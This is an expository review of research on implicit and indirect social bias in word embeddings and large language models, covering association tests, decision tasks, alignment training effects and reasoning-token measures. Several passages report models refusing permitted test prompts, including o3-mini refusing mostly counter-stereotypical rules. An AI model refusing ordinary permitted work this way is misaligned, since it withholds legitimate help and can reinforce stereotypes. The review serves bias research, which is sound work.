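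Embeddings are not necessarily a reliable picture of the world. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) points out that people mention heads more often than kidneys, although heads are no more common. It also criticises many studies of this kind for using short word lists and omitting neutral control words. *Measuring Social Biases in Masked Language Models by Proxy of Prediction Quality* (2024) cites a 2019 analysis by Ethayarajh and colleagues as showing that the WEAT overestimates bias.

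### From words to sentences

GloVe gives each word one fixed vector. Sentence encoders, which became popular around 2018, produce vectors for whole sentences. In the more advanced ones, such as Google's BERT, a word's vector depends on the words around it. May, Wang and colleagues tested sentence encoders in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019) by putting the WEAT words into bland sentences such as "This is Katie" and applying the same formulas to the sentence vectors.

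On the test of names, careers and family, three simpler encoders had effect sizes between 1.63 and 1.74. Three newer ones had effect sizes of −0.38 (ELMo), 0.35 (the first GPT) and 0.08 (BERT), none of which was statistically significant. These low scores are poor evidence that the newer models lack gender bias, because the test also had trouble detecting a preference for flowers over insects. When May and colleagues gave these three models single words, they found no significant preference. They did find one with full sentences, though it was weaker than in the simpler encoders.

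The results were also inconsistent. A model that associates men with maths rather than the arts should probably also associate them with science rather than the arts. For BERT the p-values on these two tests were 0.00001 and 0.14, and for GPT they were 0.89 and 0.0001, although the word lists were the same size. May and colleagues suggest that the bland sentences may not be as neutral to an encoder as they look to a person, or that cosine similarity is the wrong way to compare sentence vectors. They conclude that their test can reveal bias but cannot rule it out. Later measures were also inconsistent. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found that the results of such tests often conflict when researchers change the template, the choice of embedding or the formula.

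### Recording a bias or having one

Some psychologists think that people acquire implicit bias in much the way an embedding acquires its associations. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) summarises this account, in which people keep track of what occurs together from an early age, without trying to. If a group and an attribute often occur together, each brings the other to mind more easily, whatever the person believes about them.

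The word "cause" shows how this could work without any prejudice. It tends to appear near words like "damage" and "illness", while "restore" appears near "peace" and "health". Hauser and Schwarz found that people rate such words as neutral when asked, but respond to them on implicit tasks as if they were good or bad.

Payne and colleagues, who found that the average IAT scores of American states are stable, call their version of the account the "bias of crowds", after the "wisdom of crowds", in which the average of many poor guesses is a good estimate. In their view, a person's score depends on which associations the surroundings have made accessible at that moment, so it changes from day to day. Averaging over many people cancels these fluctuations and leaves what their surroundings have in common. An embedding resembles the crowd more than any one person. *Semantics derived automatically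 from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), a draft of the 2017 paper, likewise compares its results to IAT scores averaged over a population.

If the account is right, associations in text should match those in people. Caliskan and colleagues showed only that the same stereotypes appear in both. In *Modelling Implicit Bias in Gender–Career Associations*, Porshnev, Kiy and colleagues describe a more direct test by Bhatia and Walasek (2023), in which WEAT scores correlated at .36 with human IAT data. Associations in language matched people's implicit attitudes better than their explicit ones, as the account predicts. Porshnev and colleagues also compared 25 language models with the response times of more than 800,000 people who took an IAT on gender and careers. Many models correlated well with the human data, though the large language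 models behaved differently from simpler ones.

These correlations cannot show that people get their biases from language, because people's biases also shape the text they write. Caliskan and colleagues propose that researchers treat exposure to language as the default explanation for prejudice and check whether it is enough before turning to more complicated ones. That is a reasonable research strategy, but the evidence so far does not establish that exposure to language is enough to explain prejudice.

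The account also complicates the claim that a model "has" a bias, because an association in an embedding is first a record of how people have written. Social scientists use embeddings to study that record. Jones et al., in *Stereotypical Gender Associations*, built them from books published in each decade from 1800 to 2000 to trace how closely English linked each gender to careers, family, science and the arts. It would be odd to call these embeddings sexist, since a historian needs them to preserve the stereotypes of the time.

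Learned associations start to matter for fairness when a program uses them. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues imagine a simple program that rates film reviews by adding up how positive each word's associations are. It would score a review lower if the actors had Black names. They also found gender bias in Google Translate. Turkish uses one pronoun for "he" and "she", but the service translated the Turkish for "he or she is a doctor" as "He is a doctor" and the equivalent sentence about a nurse as "She is a nurse". Across the 50 occupations they studied, the gender association in the embedding predicted the translated pronoun almost perfectly.

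It is clearer, then, to say that a model contains an association, and that it has a bias only when the association affects what it does. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues similarly distinguish a system's perception of the world from its actions. They doubt that developers should try to remove associations from embeddings, because a link between gender and occupation that would be harmful in a hiring tool is useful for studying old job advertisements.

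### Whether associations predict behaviour

Researchers call a measure intrinsic if it scores a model's internal representations, as the WEAT does, and extrinsic if it scores the model's behaviour in a task. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025) explain in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* that intrinsic and extrinsic describe where a bias is located, whereas implicit and explicit describe how openly the model expresses it.

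Much early work on removing bias from embeddings assumed that a lower intrinsic bias score would mean fairer behaviour. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They describe how the WEAT, which was first used to show that embeddings contain human-like associations, became a predictor of bias through "a somewhat muddy logical journey".

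The researchers used word2vec and fastText embeddings in two kinds of system. One worked out whom a pronoun refers to, as in "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", where a biased system may fail to link "she" to the farmer. The other detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets. They made the embeddings more or less biased by removing certain sentences from the training text or by moving the finished vectors. Each time, they measured the WEAT score and the gap in the system's accuracy between groups. If the WEAT predicts unfair behaviour, the two should rise and fall together.

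They did so only in a few conditions. Pronouns showed a moderate positive correlation with word2vec and none with fastText. English hate speech showed no overall relationship, because adjusting the finished vectors gave a positive correlation for one measure of accuracy and altering the training text gave a negative one. For Spanish, no condition showed a positive correlation overall. The choice of algorithm could even change which group had higher precision (the share of flagged tweets that really were hate speech). Before any adjustment, precision with fastText was 10 points higher for tweets targeting men than for tweets targeting women, but with word2vec it was 4 points lower.

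One possible explanation is that the WEAT and the tasks used different words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) reports a re-analysis that took the WEAT word lists from the task data. The correlations were moderate to high for pronouns but remained close to zero for hate speech. Even for pronouns, an embedding with a WEAT score of zero had an accuracy gap of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports that an intrinsic measure correlated strongly with behaviour on the same dataset, but explained only 2.5% of the variation when the researchers calculated it on another dataset. An intrinsic score may therefore predict a model's behaviour on much the same words, but it is a poor guide to the model's behaviour in general.

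Modern language models gave similar results. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) compared 19 of them, including versions of BERT and GPT-2, in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*. For each measure, they calculated how much a model's scores varied between groups, then checked whether models with large differences on one measure also had them on another. For toxicity and sentiment, the correlations between intrinsic and extrinsic measures ranged from −.58 to .73, and few were significantly positive. None of the correlations for stereotypes was significant.

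Matching the intrinsic and extrinsic measures more closely improved their correlation in some cases. An intrinsic score based on pleasant and unpleasant words correlated at only .21 with gender differences in how toxic the models' writing was. When Cao and colleagues used toxic words instead, the correlation rose to .91, but the equivalent figure for race stayed at .41. The extrinsic measures were also unstable. Making GPT-2 choose its words more randomly raised the share of negative sentences from 4.6% to 15.6%. Some of the weak correlations may therefore come from poor tests of behaviour rather than from flaws in the intrinsic measures.

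Correlations between models also cannot show what happens when a developer reduces an association in one model. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested this by altering associations in RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, and then fine-tuning it, or training it further for a particular task. One task was to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. The model was 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon when the original biography used "he" as when it used "she". Weakening the model's links between pronouns and occupations before fine-tuning left such gaps almost unchanged. The gaps after the strongest adjustment correlated at .96 with those after no adjustment.

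The fine-tuning data mattered more than the model's original association. When the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the model's success rate for women relative to men was 6.5% higher. Reducing the original association substantially, by about as much as the adjustment did for nurses, corresponded to a rise of only 0.5% in that ratio, which Steed and colleagues describe as a small increase in bias. Balancing the numbers of men and women in the fine-tuning data still did not remove the gaps.

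Steed and colleagues' second task, detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia, helps explain why. RoBERTa tended to flag harmless comments that mentioned certain groups, and it labelled the single word "gay" as toxic. Removing every mention of these groups from the fine-tuning data did not fix this, probably because the model's earlier training data included such words used as insults on the web. A version with no earlier training developed the same bias from even a few mentions in the fine-tuning data. The bias disappeared only in a model with neither the earlier training nor the mentions. Either was enough to cause the bias, so reducing one had little effect. A model's early training can therefore cause biased behaviour even though a measured association does not predict it.

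*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports that retraining a whole model to reduce bias on one task also leaves less bias after the model is fine-tuned on another. Steed and colleagues consider their results broadly compatible with this finding. Retraining may succeed where adjusting the embeddings fails because it changes how the model uses its associations.

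Abramski and colleagues also object that these studies measured associations inside the models. Prompting a model to reveal its associations may predict its behaviour better, as Bai and colleagues report for their own test. The most recent evidence suggests that this does not hold everywhere. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) tested eight current models with Chilean surnames, some of which are associated with the country's elite. In one set of prompts, the models had to estimate a person's education from the surname alone. In another, they had to score applicants for jobs, fellowships, university places and legal aid, whose applications were identical except for the name.

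In the first task, seven of the eight models gave people with elite surnames a significantly higher chance of a prestigious education than people with common surnames. The difference ranged from 7 percentage points for Llama 4 Maverick to 62 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. All eight also rated elite surnames above equally rare ones with no such status, so rarity alone does not explain the difference. When the prompt allowed them to decline, four models always refused to guess. In the second task, five models, including Gemini, treated elite and common surnames almost identically, with differences well below a tenth of a standard deviation. The largest effect in favour of elite names was Llama's, at 0.095 standard deviations.

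Across the eight models, the correlation between association and favouritism was .20, which *Abdullah X* describes as an imprecise estimate. The usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about −.6 to .8. The models also showed hardly any favouritism, which makes a strong correlation hard to find. The individual cases are more informative. Gemini had the strongest association and still scored the applicants fairly, but each application contained four kinds of relevant evidence. A surname could affect a model's scores more when there is little other evidence.

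## Bias that appears only under indirect questions

Unlike a word embedding, a language model can answer a direct question about women or Black people, so researchers can compare its answers with its behaviour in other tasks. Bai and colleagues, whose tests several later studies reuse, call a bias "implicit" when it is measured indirectly. They stress that an indirect measurement does not show whether a person or a machine is conscious of the association.

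### GPT-4 on direct tests

Bai and colleagues first checked how GPT-4 did on existing tests of bias. One of these, the Bias Benchmark for QA, includes questions that the accompanying text does not answer. A passage might mention a Black person and a White person who are out of work, and the question might ask which of them didn't work hard enough to keep their job. On such questions, GPT-4 correctly replied 98% of the time that it couldn't tell. Its lowest rate on any topic was 94%, for age.

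Another test consisted of 70 yes-or-no decisions about a person whose race, gender and age the researchers varied. According to the supplement by Bai and colleagues, GPT-4 said yes in 89.2% of decisions about White people and 90.8% of those about Black people, and in 90.3% of decisions about women and 89.5% of those about men. In a third test, GPT-4 continued texts about different groups, and its continuations were similar in sentiment and emotion across groups. GPT-4 was close to unbiased on these tests.

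### The Word Association Test

Bai and colleagues then turned the Implicit Association Test into a prompt, which they call the LLM Word Association Test. The model receives two words that stand for groups, such as "Julia" and "Ben", and a shuffled list of attributes, half stereotypical of one group and half of the other. It has to write one of the two group words after each attribute, and nothing else. The score depends only on these choices, not on response times.

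In one published example, GPT-4 had to attach "girl" or "boy" to 14 school subjects. It sorted them like this:

| | Girl | Boy |
|---|---|---|
| Humanities | English, humanities, music, arts, literature | philosophy, history |
| Sciences | biology, chemistry | physics, astronomy, engineering, maths, geology |

Call the two group words a and b, and the attributes stereotypical of each A and B. If N(a, A) is the number of words from A that the model gave to a, the score is

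bias = N(a, A) / [N(a, A) + N(a, B)] + N(b, B) / [N(b, A) + N(b, B)] − 1

Five of the seven subjects that went to "girl" are humanities, and five of the seven that went to "boy" are sciences, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. A perfectly stereotypical list scores 1, a perfectly counter-stereotypical one scores −1, and a balanced one scores 0. (Bai and colleagues describe this list as making GPT-4 250% more likely to associate science with boys. Five against two is two and a half times as many, or 150% more.)

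A single list is weak evidence of bias, because GPT-4 would have scored 0.43 or higher about one time in seven if it had assigned seven subjects to each word at random. The researchers therefore ran each test 50 times on every model, shuffling the words each time. They did this for four versions of each test, three with different wordings of the instructions and one with synonyms in place of the original attributes. Across 21 stereotypes and eight models, this came to 33,600 prompts.

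Bai and colleagues calculate the score in two different ways. In another of their examples, Julia gets three of the seven wedding words and Ben gets six of the seven office words, for a score of 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29. Here they divide by the number of words in each category, but their printed formula divides by the number of words each name received. Julia received four words and Ben ten, so the formula gives 3/4 + 6/10 − 1 = 0.35. The two methods agree whenever each name receives half the words, as in the list of school subjects. Apsel and Jones, who reuse the test, divide by category, which is safer because the printed formula requires dividing by zero if a model gives every word to the same name.

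### What the eight models did

The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, and four open models based on Meta's Llama. Of the 21 stereotypes, nine concerned race, four gender, three religion and five health, which included age and weight. By the researchers' count, the models as a group showed bias on 19. Larger models tended to have higher bias scores. In the first large-scale run, the average score across all stereotypes was 0.41 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.39 for GPT-4, but only 0.03 for the smallest Llama model.

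Here are some of the scores from that run:

| Stereotype | Words for the two groups | GPT-4 | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people and unpleasantness | black, white | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Dark skin and unpleasantness | dark, light | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Black people and weapons | black, white | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Black people and unpleasantness | surnames such as Johnson and Miller | 0.00 | −0.03 |
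| Hispanic people and unpleasantness | Hispanic and White surnames | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Women and home, men and careers | names such as Julia and Ben | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Women and humanities, men and science | words such as girl and boy | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Disability and unpleasantness | disabled, abled | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Old age and unpleasantness | old, young | 0.68 | 0.42 |

Bai and colleagues report that race produced the strongest bias of the four areas, but the result depended on which words stood for race. Most models sorted almost perfectly along stereotyped lines when the words were "black" and "white" or "dark" and "light". For Black, Hispanic, Asian and Arab surnames, the averages were around zero or slightly negative. Surnames are a weak test for Black Americans, since many White Americans share surnames such as Johnson. That doesn't explain the result for Asian surnames such as Kim,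 which are much clearer signals of race.

Scores could also depend heavily on the words used for the attributes. GPT-4's score for gender and careers ranged from 0.76 to 0.92 across the three wordings of the instructions, but fell to 0.17 when the researchers replaced the attributes with synonyms. Averaged over all models and stereotypes, the synonyms made hardly any difference. The broad pattern is therefore more trustworthy than any one figure in the table.

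Telling GPT-4 to treat people equally, whatever their race, gender, religion or age, lowered its average bias score from 0.40 to 0.24. Apsel and Jones found that letting models reason before they answer also reduces the scores on some stereotypes.

Later studies have found the same gap between direct and indirect tests for other groups and in other languages. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports on seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, in English and Spanish. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but in most cases they attached negative words to "transgender" and positive words to "cisgender". Liang and Mahmoud tested GPT-4 in five languages in *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025). Of the dimensions they examined, age showed the least bias on direct questions and the most on the word test.

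### From word lists to decisions

Bai and colleagues built a second test, the LLM Relative Decision Test, to see whether the same stereotypes affect decisions, since a word list harms nobody by itself. The model writes short profiles of two people, one from each group, and then recommends which of two roles each should take. Julia and Ben's workshops are one example. In other scenarios, the model decides which of two applicants should work as an executive and which as a secretary, or which of two preschoolers, one Black and one White, should draw "painful" and which "joyful". The researchers chose situations in which no single answer would be blatantly discriminatory. In the gender scenarios, they also asked what people should do, so that a model could not simply describe how things are.

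The score is the share of decisions that go against the marginalised group, and 0.5 means no bias. The eight models averaged 0.65 in the first large-scale run. GPT-4 divided the workshops along stereotypical lines 86% of the time. The models declined to answer about a fifth of the decision prompts, most often when the topic was guilt or weapons.

Some of this bias may enter before the decision. In one of the published answers, GPT-4 recommends Daniel for a workshop on the word "professional" because of his corporate experience, and Julia for one on "home" because of her expertise in home management. GPT-4 had invented both backgrounds. The recommendations are sensible given those profiles, and the stereotype is in the profiles. An employer who supplies real applications gives a model less opportunity to invent backgrounds. This may partly explain why Abdullah X, who gave models identical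 applications under different surnames, found hardly any favouritism.

To find out whether associations predict decisions, the researchers had GPT-4 do both tasks one after the other and analysed 617 results. If p is the probability of a biased decision, the model they fitted is

log[p / (1 − p)] = 0.457 + 0.986 × (word association score)

Each one-point rise in the association score therefore multiplies the odds of a biased decision by e^0.986, or about 2.68. Bai and colleagues write that the "chance" rises by this much, but the figure applies to odds, not probability. The formula gives a 61% probability of a biased decision at an association score of 0 and 81% at the maximum score of 1. So GPT-4 was more likely than not to make a biased decision even when its word list showed no bias. The correlation between the two scores on individual prompts was .35.

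Even this moderate link may be overstated, because GPT-4 made its decisions with its own word list already in the conversation. After writing "wedding – Julia", it may have been continuing a pattern. The researchers put both tasks in one prompt so that they could pair the results, as a psychologist pairs two tests taken by the same person. But psychologists can give the tests a day or a week apart.

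The two tasks also used matching content. Bai and colleagues accept that this may make the results less relevant to ordinary use, but they also see it as an improvement on earlier studies of intrinsic and extrinsic measures, in which mismatched tests may have hidden a real connection. Both points are fair, and together they suggest that a word association score is informative mainly about decisions that closely resemble the word test.

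A model's associations did not always match its decisions. In a pilot run, GPT-4 associated nearly all the unpleasant words with "fat" and the pleasant ones with "thin", scoring 0.997. Yet when asked to cast a fat and a thin actress in two films, it gave the thin one the unpleasant theme about 92% of the time. GPT-4 only weakly associated men with powerful words, scoring 0.13, but in the decision test it made the man the leader almost every time.

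GPT-4 showed less bias when the researchers described one person and asked for a yes or no than when they asked it to choose between two people. On a scale where 1 means that it always said yes, Julia scored 1.00 for the home workshop and 0.94 for the career workshop, while Ben scored 1.00 for careers and 0.69 for home. A model can approve everyone when it is asked about one person at a time, but when it has to choose between two people, a slight preference can lead to the same outcome every time. Bai and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback could make this worse, because people train the model by comparing answers, but they did not test the idea.

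The right format depends on how the model will be used. GPT-4's good record on the 70 yes-or-no decisions is reassuring only about uses that don't require comparing people, such as checking whether each applicant meets a minimum standard. It doesn't offer the same reassurance about ranking a shortlist, which does require comparison.

### Artificial tests and ordinary use

Most people don't ask a language model to sort words or assign workshops to an invented couple. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) investigated whether artificial tests of this kind predict bias in more realistic tasks. They studied a similar stereotype, the link between gender and occupation, in seven models, but did not include the Word Association Test.

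Lum and colleagues used two kinds of artificial tests. In one, a model had to identify the person a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." In the other, the researchers gave it a fragment such as "accountant is" and compared the probabilities of male and female words coming next. For the realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, descriptions of imaginary users of a product, and simple paragraphs for people learning English. The researchers repeated each task many times for 40 occupations and counted the pronouns.

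The study measured bias in three ways: how closely the results followed stereotypes, how far they were from an even split between men and women, and how much they favoured men overall. Among three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three measures in the artificial tests. The three realistic tasks gave nine comparisons, and it was the least biased in only two of them. Picking a model at random would identify the least biased one in three of the nine on average. The results for four versions of Google's Flan-PaLM were similarly inconsistent.

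The realistic tasks did not agree well with one another either, so a developer who checked only the bedtime stories would learn little about bias in the language exercises. This makes it hard to attribute the disagreement to the artificial tests alone. Gender bias in these models seems to vary with the task, so there is no single amount for a test to measure. The study covers few models, all of them now old. In the published version, Lum and colleagues conclude that there may not yet be evidence to justify using standard benchmarks as reliable proxies for real-world bias.

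Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) found in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* that common bias measures, such as the average gap in performance between groups, do not reliably reveal disparities in who is selected for a limited number of jobs or loans. Selection depends on who ranks highest, and two groups with similar averages can have very different numbers of people near the top.

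### Black and white as colours

Alignment training clearly affects how models answer direct questions, but its effect on indirect ones is less clear. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, compared Meta's Llama 3 70B before and after this training, using 9,232 prompts. In the direct version, the model rated how strongly it agreed that "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". In the indirect version, it paired the words itself. The researchers matched the two versions in length, wording and content.

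| | Before alignment training | After | No bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions: biased answers | 49.6% | 8.13% | 0% |
| Indirect questions: "black" paired with the negative item | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Training that nearly eliminated the direct bias made the indirect bias much stronger. The researchers suspected that the trained model was treating "black" and "white" as colours. To test this, they added a prefix making it clear that the words were colours, and the result hardly changed, at 93.6%. When they replaced the words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the figure fell to 38.5%. This is below 50%, which indicates a slight bias against the stereotype.

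Sun and colleagues also examined the internal representations of a smaller version of the model, Llama 3 8B. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. The researchers copied the activations for "black" and "white" from the word-pairing prompts into another prompt, which asked whether an unnamed term referred to race or color. They measured how much the copied activations changed the probability of each answer, and subtracted the change for "race" from the change for "color". A positive result means the model represented the words more as colors than as races.

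After alignment training, the result was 0.188 for the ordinary word-pairing prompts and 0.189 for those that mentioned colour. For names it was −0.345, so the model could represent race when the context made it clear. Before the training, all three results were close to zero. Sun and colleagues conclude that alignment training makes a model careful about race but also less likely to represent race when the wording is ambiguous. They compare this to people who avoid mentioning race so as not to appear biased, which can allow subtle biases to persist.

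If the model makes biased pairings because it doesn't represent "black" and "white" as races, strengthening that representation should reduce them. The researchers replaced the activations for the two words with ones taken from the phrase "Race: black and white". Biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, and the change worked best in the model's early layers. They then fine-tuned the model on 431 examples that treated the two words as races, which reduced biased pairings to 42.4%.

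These interventions show that how the model interprets the words affects the pairings, but they are weaker evidence about the gap between direct and indirect bias. The researchers used the 8B model, which gave biased answers to 61.1% of the direct questions even after alignment training, so it did not fit the pattern of rejecting stereotypes when asked and following them otherwise. The fine-tuning examples also included statements about Black and White employees being treated unequally, so the model may have learned to be careful about racism in general as well as what the words meant. That would explain why its biased answers to direct questions also fell, to 11.5% or less, when the researchers fine-tuned the early layers or all layers.

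A less alarming interpretation of the same findings is that "black" and "white" are bad test items. English has many gloomy expressions that use the colour black, such as "a black mood" and "a black mark". If a model takes "black" as a colour and pairs it with "tragic", the pairing reveals little about how it would treat a Black person. Most of the scores from Bai and colleagues fit this interpretation. In their large-scale runs, the only high racial averages came from words that are also colours or shades, and the averages for surnames were close to zero. The pilot run fits less well, because GPT-4 scored 0.89 for Hispanic names and 0.56 for Arab ones.

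Sun and colleagues anticipate this objection. They count a pairing as biased if someone could plausibly read it as racial, regardless of how the model interprets it. That is reasonable for judging text that people will read, since a list assigning "guilty" to "black" may be offensive even if nobody meant it that way. But it is a poor way to predict how a model will treat applicants or defendants, whose names and other details make race clear. The 38.5% is more relevant to that prediction than the 91.4%.

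Neither interpretation fully explains why alignment training raised the indirect score. The cause may be the model's greater tendency to see colours, or it may be that models become much better at following instructions at this stage. A model that does the task poorly before alignment training will make some pairings more or less at random, which pulls its score towards 50%. The small Llama models in the study by Bai and colleagues may have scored low for the same reason.

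The problem with colour words does not affect the rest of the Word Association Test. "Julia", "girl" and "transgender" have no second meaning that could explain the results, so the evidence for indirect bias is stronger for gender than for race.

### Giving people the model's test

Abramski and colleagues defend word association prompts by arguing that they specifically target implicit bias and closely resemble how psychologists test people. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, tested this by giving people the same task as the models.

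Straattaal, or "street language", is a variety of Dutch that developed in multicultural cities. It borrows words from languages such as Sranan, spoken in Suriname. For example, money is "doekoe" instead of the standard "geld". Models had to match each word with one of two names, such as Mohamed or Thomas. On the scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.80 for linking Straattaal to people with a migration background. Of the seven models, only Qwen3-30B, at 0.05, showed almost no association.

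Forty Dutch speakers then did a shorter version of the task four times each. Their average score was 0.84, and in 100 of the 160 tests they sorted every word according to the stereotype. Such uniform answers suggest that people noticed the two kinds of word, guessed what the names stood for and applied a rule. They had time to think and could see what they were choosing, which the IAT is designed to prevent by timing responses. Oldenhof and colleagues conclude that, for people, this test indirectly collects deliberate answers and does not measure automatic associations.

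This does not mean that the models also applied a rule. Their answers varied more from word to word than people's did, and naming the language varieties and social groups in the prompt raised the models' scores but did not change people's. Still, if the test doesn't detect automatic bias in people, its resemblance to the IAT is no reason to think it detects such bias in models.

The researchers also compared indirect and direct measures. Another 83 people took an IAT and rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they linked each variety to a migration background. The correlation between the two was only .19, which is typical of such studies. For the models, the correlation between the word test and the ratings was .58. When the prompts named the varieties and groups, it rose to .67 or .73 (the paper gives both figures). Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that in people the two measures reflect partly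 different processes, while in models both draw on the same learned associations.

That explanation is plausible, but the correlations are not strictly comparable. The one for people is based on differences between individuals who took a timed test, while the one for models is based on seven very different systems, each answering from no particular perspective, as a speaker of Straattaal, and as a non-speaker. The assigned perspectives and the general differences between models could raise or lower both of the models' scores together. A fairer comparison would use the word test for people as well. People's results on that test did not correlate significantly with their ratings, but so many people were at or near the maximum that there was little variation to correlate.

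Straattaal also differs from the stereotypes in the study by Bai and colleagues because the link is partly factual. The variety did develop among the descendants of migrants, and a person who gives "doekoe" to Mohamed may know this. Most of the models, like people, also expressed the link in their direct answers. GPT-5.1's direct ratings of the two varieties differed by 50 points, compared with 45 for people. A bias that shows up in an indirect test can therefore also appear in direct answers. Whether the two kinds of test give different results probably depends on whether alignment training has taught a model to avoid the direct question, as it has with blatant statements about women or Black people.

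Models may also interpret the word association test as a request for stereotypes. *Could you be wrong* (2025) describes giving ChatGPT one of the prompts from Bai and colleagues, with the names Sara and John, and then asking whether it could be wrong. The paper takes the reply as evidence that ChatGPT had read the original prompt in light of stereotypes. This is a single example, and a model's account of an earlier answer may be inaccurate, but the interpretation is plausible. The word "salary" has no inherent link to Sara or John, and the instructions forbid any comment, so a stereotype is the most obvious basis for choosing.

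Direct tests often let the model decline to answer. The correct answer on the Bias Benchmark for QA was that there was not enough information, and four of the eight models in Abdullah X's study always declined to guess someone's education from a surname when the prompt let them. Some of the difference between direct and indirect results may therefore come from whether the model can decline. Researchers could test this by adding a "neither" option to the word test or by removing the option to decline from the direct one.

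Indirect tests show that a model can reject a stereotype when asked about it and still follow it when sorting words or assigning roles. Unbiased answers to direct questions are therefore poor evidence that a model is fair in other tasks. The tests do not show that the bias is automatic or hidden, or that it will affect decisions when the model has real information about the people involved.

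## Automatic or unreported bias: what a model's written reasoning shows

The automatic and unconscious senses of "implicit" have only rough counterparts in language models. Reasoning models make these counterparts easier to study because they write out their steps before answering. Researchers can measure how much a model writes, compare its answers with and without reasoning, or check whether the reasoning mentions a job applicant's race.

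### Counting tokens instead of milliseconds

The IAT treats a delay as a sign of effort. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, looked for a similar sign in the number of reasoning tokens a model uses. They argue that tests of which words a model pairs, such as the Word Association Test, capture the outcome of its processing but not the effort involved.

In one of Lee and Lai's tests, each prompt lists male names, female names, career words and family words, and then gives a rule. In one condition, the rule is to categorise men as related to career and women as related to family. In the other, the rule is reversed. The model then categorises a single name, such as Steve. Because the rule determines the answer, Lee and Lai measure how much the model writes before giving it. They built ten tests of this kind from the associations that Caliskan and colleagues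 had examined in word embeddings, and sent each commercial model 12,920 prompts.

These are the average token counts for three of the five models on four of the tests:

| Test | o3-mini: usual rule | o3-mini: reversed | DeepSeek-R1: usual rule | DeepSeek-R1: reversed | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: usual rule | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 64 | 126 | 196 | 259 | 232 | 253 |
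| White names pleasant, Black names unpleasant | 330 | 522 | 222 | 230 | 386 | 339 |
| Men career, women family | 70 | 99 | 177 | 209 | 280 | 213 |
| Men science, women arts | 92 | 154 | 181 | 205 | 230 | 183 |

OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more tokens on average when the rule went against the usual association, and the difference was significant in nine of the ten tests. DeepSeek-R1 and two small open models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B, showed the same pattern in most tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead used more tokens when the rule matched the stereotype in every test of race or gender.

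Claude refused to answer 21% of all prompts, gpt-oss-20b 19% and o3-mini 6%, and nearly all these refusals came in the three race tests. Of o3-mini's refusals, 85% were of the reversed rule, which asked it to put Black names with pleasant words, while 84% of Claude's were of the stereotypical rule. Lee and Lai find o3-mini's pattern particularly worrying because a safeguard that blocks counter-stereotypical answers could reinforce stereotypes.

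Refusals were longer than other answers, so Lee and Lai left them out of the main comparison. This makes the race results for Claude hard to interpret, because Claude answered only about a fifth of the race prompts that had a stereotypical rule, and those may be unusual. But refusals cannot explain the whole reversal, because Claude refused only 13 of the gender prompts and the reversal was stronger for gender than for race.

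### What a longer answer measures

A model performs a series of computations for every token, so more tokens mean more computation. Efficiency in Bargh's sense depends on how little attention a process needs, which is not quite the same thing. People taking the IAT sort words as fast as they can, whereas Lee and Lai's models were under no time pressure. A long answer to the reversed rule doesn't show what the model would have done with fewer tokens to reason with.

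Models may also write more for reasons unrelated to overcoming an association. In their analysis of topics, Lee and Lai found discussion of the task's relevance to bias in 88% of Claude's reasoning, compared with less than 4% for the other models they could examine. Claude mentioned the "IAT" 1,672 times. A model will write more if it is working out whether to follow an offensive rule or rereading a strange rule to make sure it has understood, and the token count doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

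Lee and Lai suggest that safety training caused Claude's reversal, but their data don't fully explain how, and they leave the mechanism as an open question. Claude mentioned the IAT far more often under the reversed rule, although it wrote less overall under that rule in the race tests. In the gender tests, where the reversal was strongest, it mentioned the IAT only twice.

In the tests that compared flowers with insects and musical instruments with weapons, all five models used more tokens when they had to call insects or weapons pleasant. For gpt-oss-20b, the standardised difference was 1.23 for instruments and weapons but no more than 0.45 in any test of race or gender. Like the IAT, the method therefore seems to detect learned associations in general, most of them harmless.

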